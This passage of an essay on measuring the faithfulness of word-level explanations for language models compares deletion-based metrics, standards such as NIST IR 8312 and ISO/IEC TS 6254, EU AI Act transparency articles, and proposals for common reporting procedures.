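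Their worked example is Deletion AUC, the area under the curve of a model's confidence as a tester masks the highest-scoring features. The card warns that a technique could exploit the metric by picking features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, and that redundant features can give a good explanation a bad score. The score alone would not reveal these problems, and the card advises against using the metric by itself.

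But the example describes a fall in confidence as producing a high score, although a steep fall gives a small area under the curve, and lower values are better under the usual definition. The template has no field for the formula or for whether higher or lower values are better. Such a field would be useful because papers have often printed deletion metrics with reversed signs or inconsistent definitions.

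The two forms together still don't cover everything, because the checklist is mostly about the explanation technique and the card is for people who invent metrics. A researcher who compares LIME with integrated gradients using ordinary comprehensiveness could follow the checklist without stating the cut-offs, and would have no reason to fill in a card. Yet changing only the cut-offs raised Explanation A's score from 0.43 to 0.60.

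### Official standards and the law

Official documents are less specific than the research literature. NIST IR 8312, a 2021 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out four principles. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design. The third principle, which NIST calls "explanation accuracy", is close to faithfulness. According to the report, researchers were still developing ways to measure it.

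The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025. It describes approaches and methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, such as developers and users. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full international standard isn't yet possible. An organisation can use TS 6254 to choose an approach, but the document doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for heat-maps.

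IEEE, the engineering association, has a 2024 guide to the architecture of explainable AI (IEEE 2894), but its guides suggest options instead of imposing requirements. Its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE 7001) is stricter. It defines levels of transparency for users, accident investigators and other groups, which an assessor can check. But these levels concern what people can find out about a system, not how closely saliency scores match a model.

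Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and that rely on a high-risk system. The organisation that made the decision must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions saliency scores or names a metric.

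Even a faithful heat-map might not satisfy Article 86. If a bank uses a text model to screen loan applications, a heat-map could show which words lowered an applicant's score, but not whether an employee reviewed the score or what else the bank considered. The applicant needs to know both to understand the decision.

The Act leaves much of the technical detail of Article 13 to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies have been drafting. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so including a metric in one is probably the most direct way to give it legal force. None of the documents above yet sets a minimum faithfulness score for a word-level explanation.

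### Why agreement is difficult

One practical obstacle is that the same metric can be calculated in many ways. The four cut-off rules mentioned so far (20% alone, ERASER's five, ferret's ten and BEExAI's 30%) and the five ways of removing words that Hase and colleagues compared combine to give 20 versions of comprehensiveness. Rounding, averaging and the choice of class add more. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these free choices let people manipulate results by adjusting the settings until a favoured technique wins.

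Free choices alone can't explain the lack of a standard, because standards often settle arbitrary choices. A committee could pick deletion and ERASER's five cut-offs, which would make scores more comparable. It would be harder to pick the version that best measures faithfulness, because there is little evidence to guide that choice.

No standard has been adopted partly because people can disagree about what an explanation should measure even when they know exactly how a model works. Sarpong and Commey stress that a technique needs a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and that two reasonable definitions can give different answers when features are correlated. For example, suppose "New" and "York" always appear together in a set of texts, and a model uses only "York". If a tester replaces missing words without regard to context, "York" gets all the credit. If the tester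 averages over real texts that contain the remaining word, "New" implies "York", so the two words get equal Shapley values. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes which words the model uses and the second describes what information the words carry.

Adopting a single faithfulness standard would mean choosing between such definitions. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two techniques is correct. They cite research across six techniques and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They don't regard this as proof that the techniques are faulty, because there is no reason to expect techniques that calculate different quantities to agree.

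Another obstacle is the lack of a known right answer. Hedström and colleagues point out that no definition of a correct explanation is universally accepted. Planted words provide a known answer, but only in artificial cases.

Without a reference, researchers can't easily settle conflicts between metrics. Dhaini and colleagues used EvalxNLP's four faithfulness metrics to compare eight explanation techniques on film reviews. This table gives the ranks of four of them, with 1 as the best. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, and SHAP-I is a version of SHAP that includes interactions between words. FAD measures how steeply performance falls when the tester removes the top-ranked words.

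| Technique | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency | AUC-TP | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| LIME | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| SHAP-I | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Saliency ranks first on two metrics and last on another. Dhaini and colleagues wrote that DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness, particularly on the soft metrics, but it ranks seventh and sixth on those two in their own figures. The results include no random baseline, and some differences are small, such as the AUC-TP range of 0.488 to 0.515. The two techniques with the highest soft comprehensiveness also had the most evenly spread scores, which is consistent with the earlier concern that soft metrics reward even scores.

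### Different uses and publishing habits

Another reason DeYoung and colleagues gave for not choosing a single metric is that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use. A developer looking for errors needs to see odd clues such as "Posting". Someone deciding whether to trust a particular prediction may be helped more by an explanation that lets them anticipate the model's mistakes. A rejected loan applicant needs to know the main elements of the decision, which an explanation that is useful to the developer might not provide.

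Different uses could also lead to different choices among faithfulness metrics. In their sample card, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest prioritizing Deletion AUC when a safety audit must identify the features a model needs to work. Sufficiency is more relevant if the aim is to find a short extract that is enough to support a prediction. This is a good argument against using a single metric for everything, though researchers could still agree on one for each use.

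Publishing habits have made the problem worse. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation techniques at major AI conferences. One in three evaluated the technique only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few attractive examples, and one in five involved users in the evaluation. The papers span seven years and predate most of the criticism of deletion metrics, so current practice may be better. The review also identified 12 qualities of an explanation and 29 quantitative ways to evaluate them, according to Gipiškis and Kurasova.

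Researchers who measure their explanations often invent a new metric. Gipiškis and Kurasova cite one survey that counted close to a hundred XAI metrics and found that papers used the same name for different calculations and different names for the same quality. Dembinsky and colleagues grouped the metrics they reviewed into 41 families. Another survey found that many proposed metrics had no accompanying code.

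Researchers can publish a new metric more easily than a careful replication of an old one. People who introduce an explanation technique usually also choose the metrics for testing it. Hedström and colleagues complained that XAI papers commonly base their conclusions on one-sided and sometimes questionable evaluations, and worried that this could damage the field's credibility.

Publishing habits and inconsistent settings seem the easiest obstacles to remove, because conferences could require common settings and published code. These requirements would not provide a true explanation to calibrate metrics against, and auditors and loan applicants would still need different things from an explanation.

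### Should there be a common standard?

Seth and Sankarapu favour common metrics, arguing that inconsistent evaluation slows research, lets people manipulate comparisons, and makes it hard for regulators to judge whether an explanation is adequate. They also say these problems reinforce one another. Few evaluation methods suit language models or systems that combine text with images, so researchers improvise, and improvised methods are easier to manipulate. They call for research into metrics that resist manipulation and reflect human judgement, along with separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance.

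They cite Article 13 of the AI Act as evidence of a strong need for such metrics. The article doesn't strictly require a metric, since a developer might help people interpret a system's output with good documentation. But a regulator who receives a heat-map in that documentation has good reason to ask whether it is accurate, and at present the developer can choose which metric to use to answer.

Hedström and colleagues also wanted more standardised evaluation, but they concluded that no metric suits every task and that testers must adapt their evaluation to the application, data, model and audience. Seth and Sankarapu want metrics that suit the context too, so the two groups disagree mostly about how much of the evaluation to fix in advance.

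Setting a pass mark now would be a mistake. A regulator might, for example, require a comprehensiveness of at least 0.5. On the short reviews that Edin and colleagues used, no ranking of the words would have given one model that average, while another model could have passed with a mediocre explanation. A developer could also pass by adding a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues described.

A standard metric could also favour one family of techniques. If regulators chose a deletion metric, companies would have a reason to prefer techniques that work by deleting words, even if other techniques described the model better. Replacing the metric would be difficult once companies had built their compliance procedures around it.

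These objections are weaker against a standard procedure that sets no pass mark. Researchers could agree to report comprehensiveness and sufficiency at ERASER's five cut-offs, state how they removed words, and include a random baseline. They could still add any other metrics they preferred. This would let readers compare studies of the same model and make it harder to report only the metric on which a new technique does best, though it would not establish which explanation is the most faithful.

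Disclosure would have even fewer disadvantages, which is probably why both 2026 proposals rely on it. Sarpong and Commey explicitly call their checklist a proposal, not a standard the community has ratified. Gipiškis and Kurasova accept that a well-designed card will fail if nobody uses it, and suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the reproducibility checklists major conferences already use. They consider a requirement enforced by reviewers the strongest option, but hope lighter forms and partly automated drafting will first persuade authors to adopt the card voluntarily.
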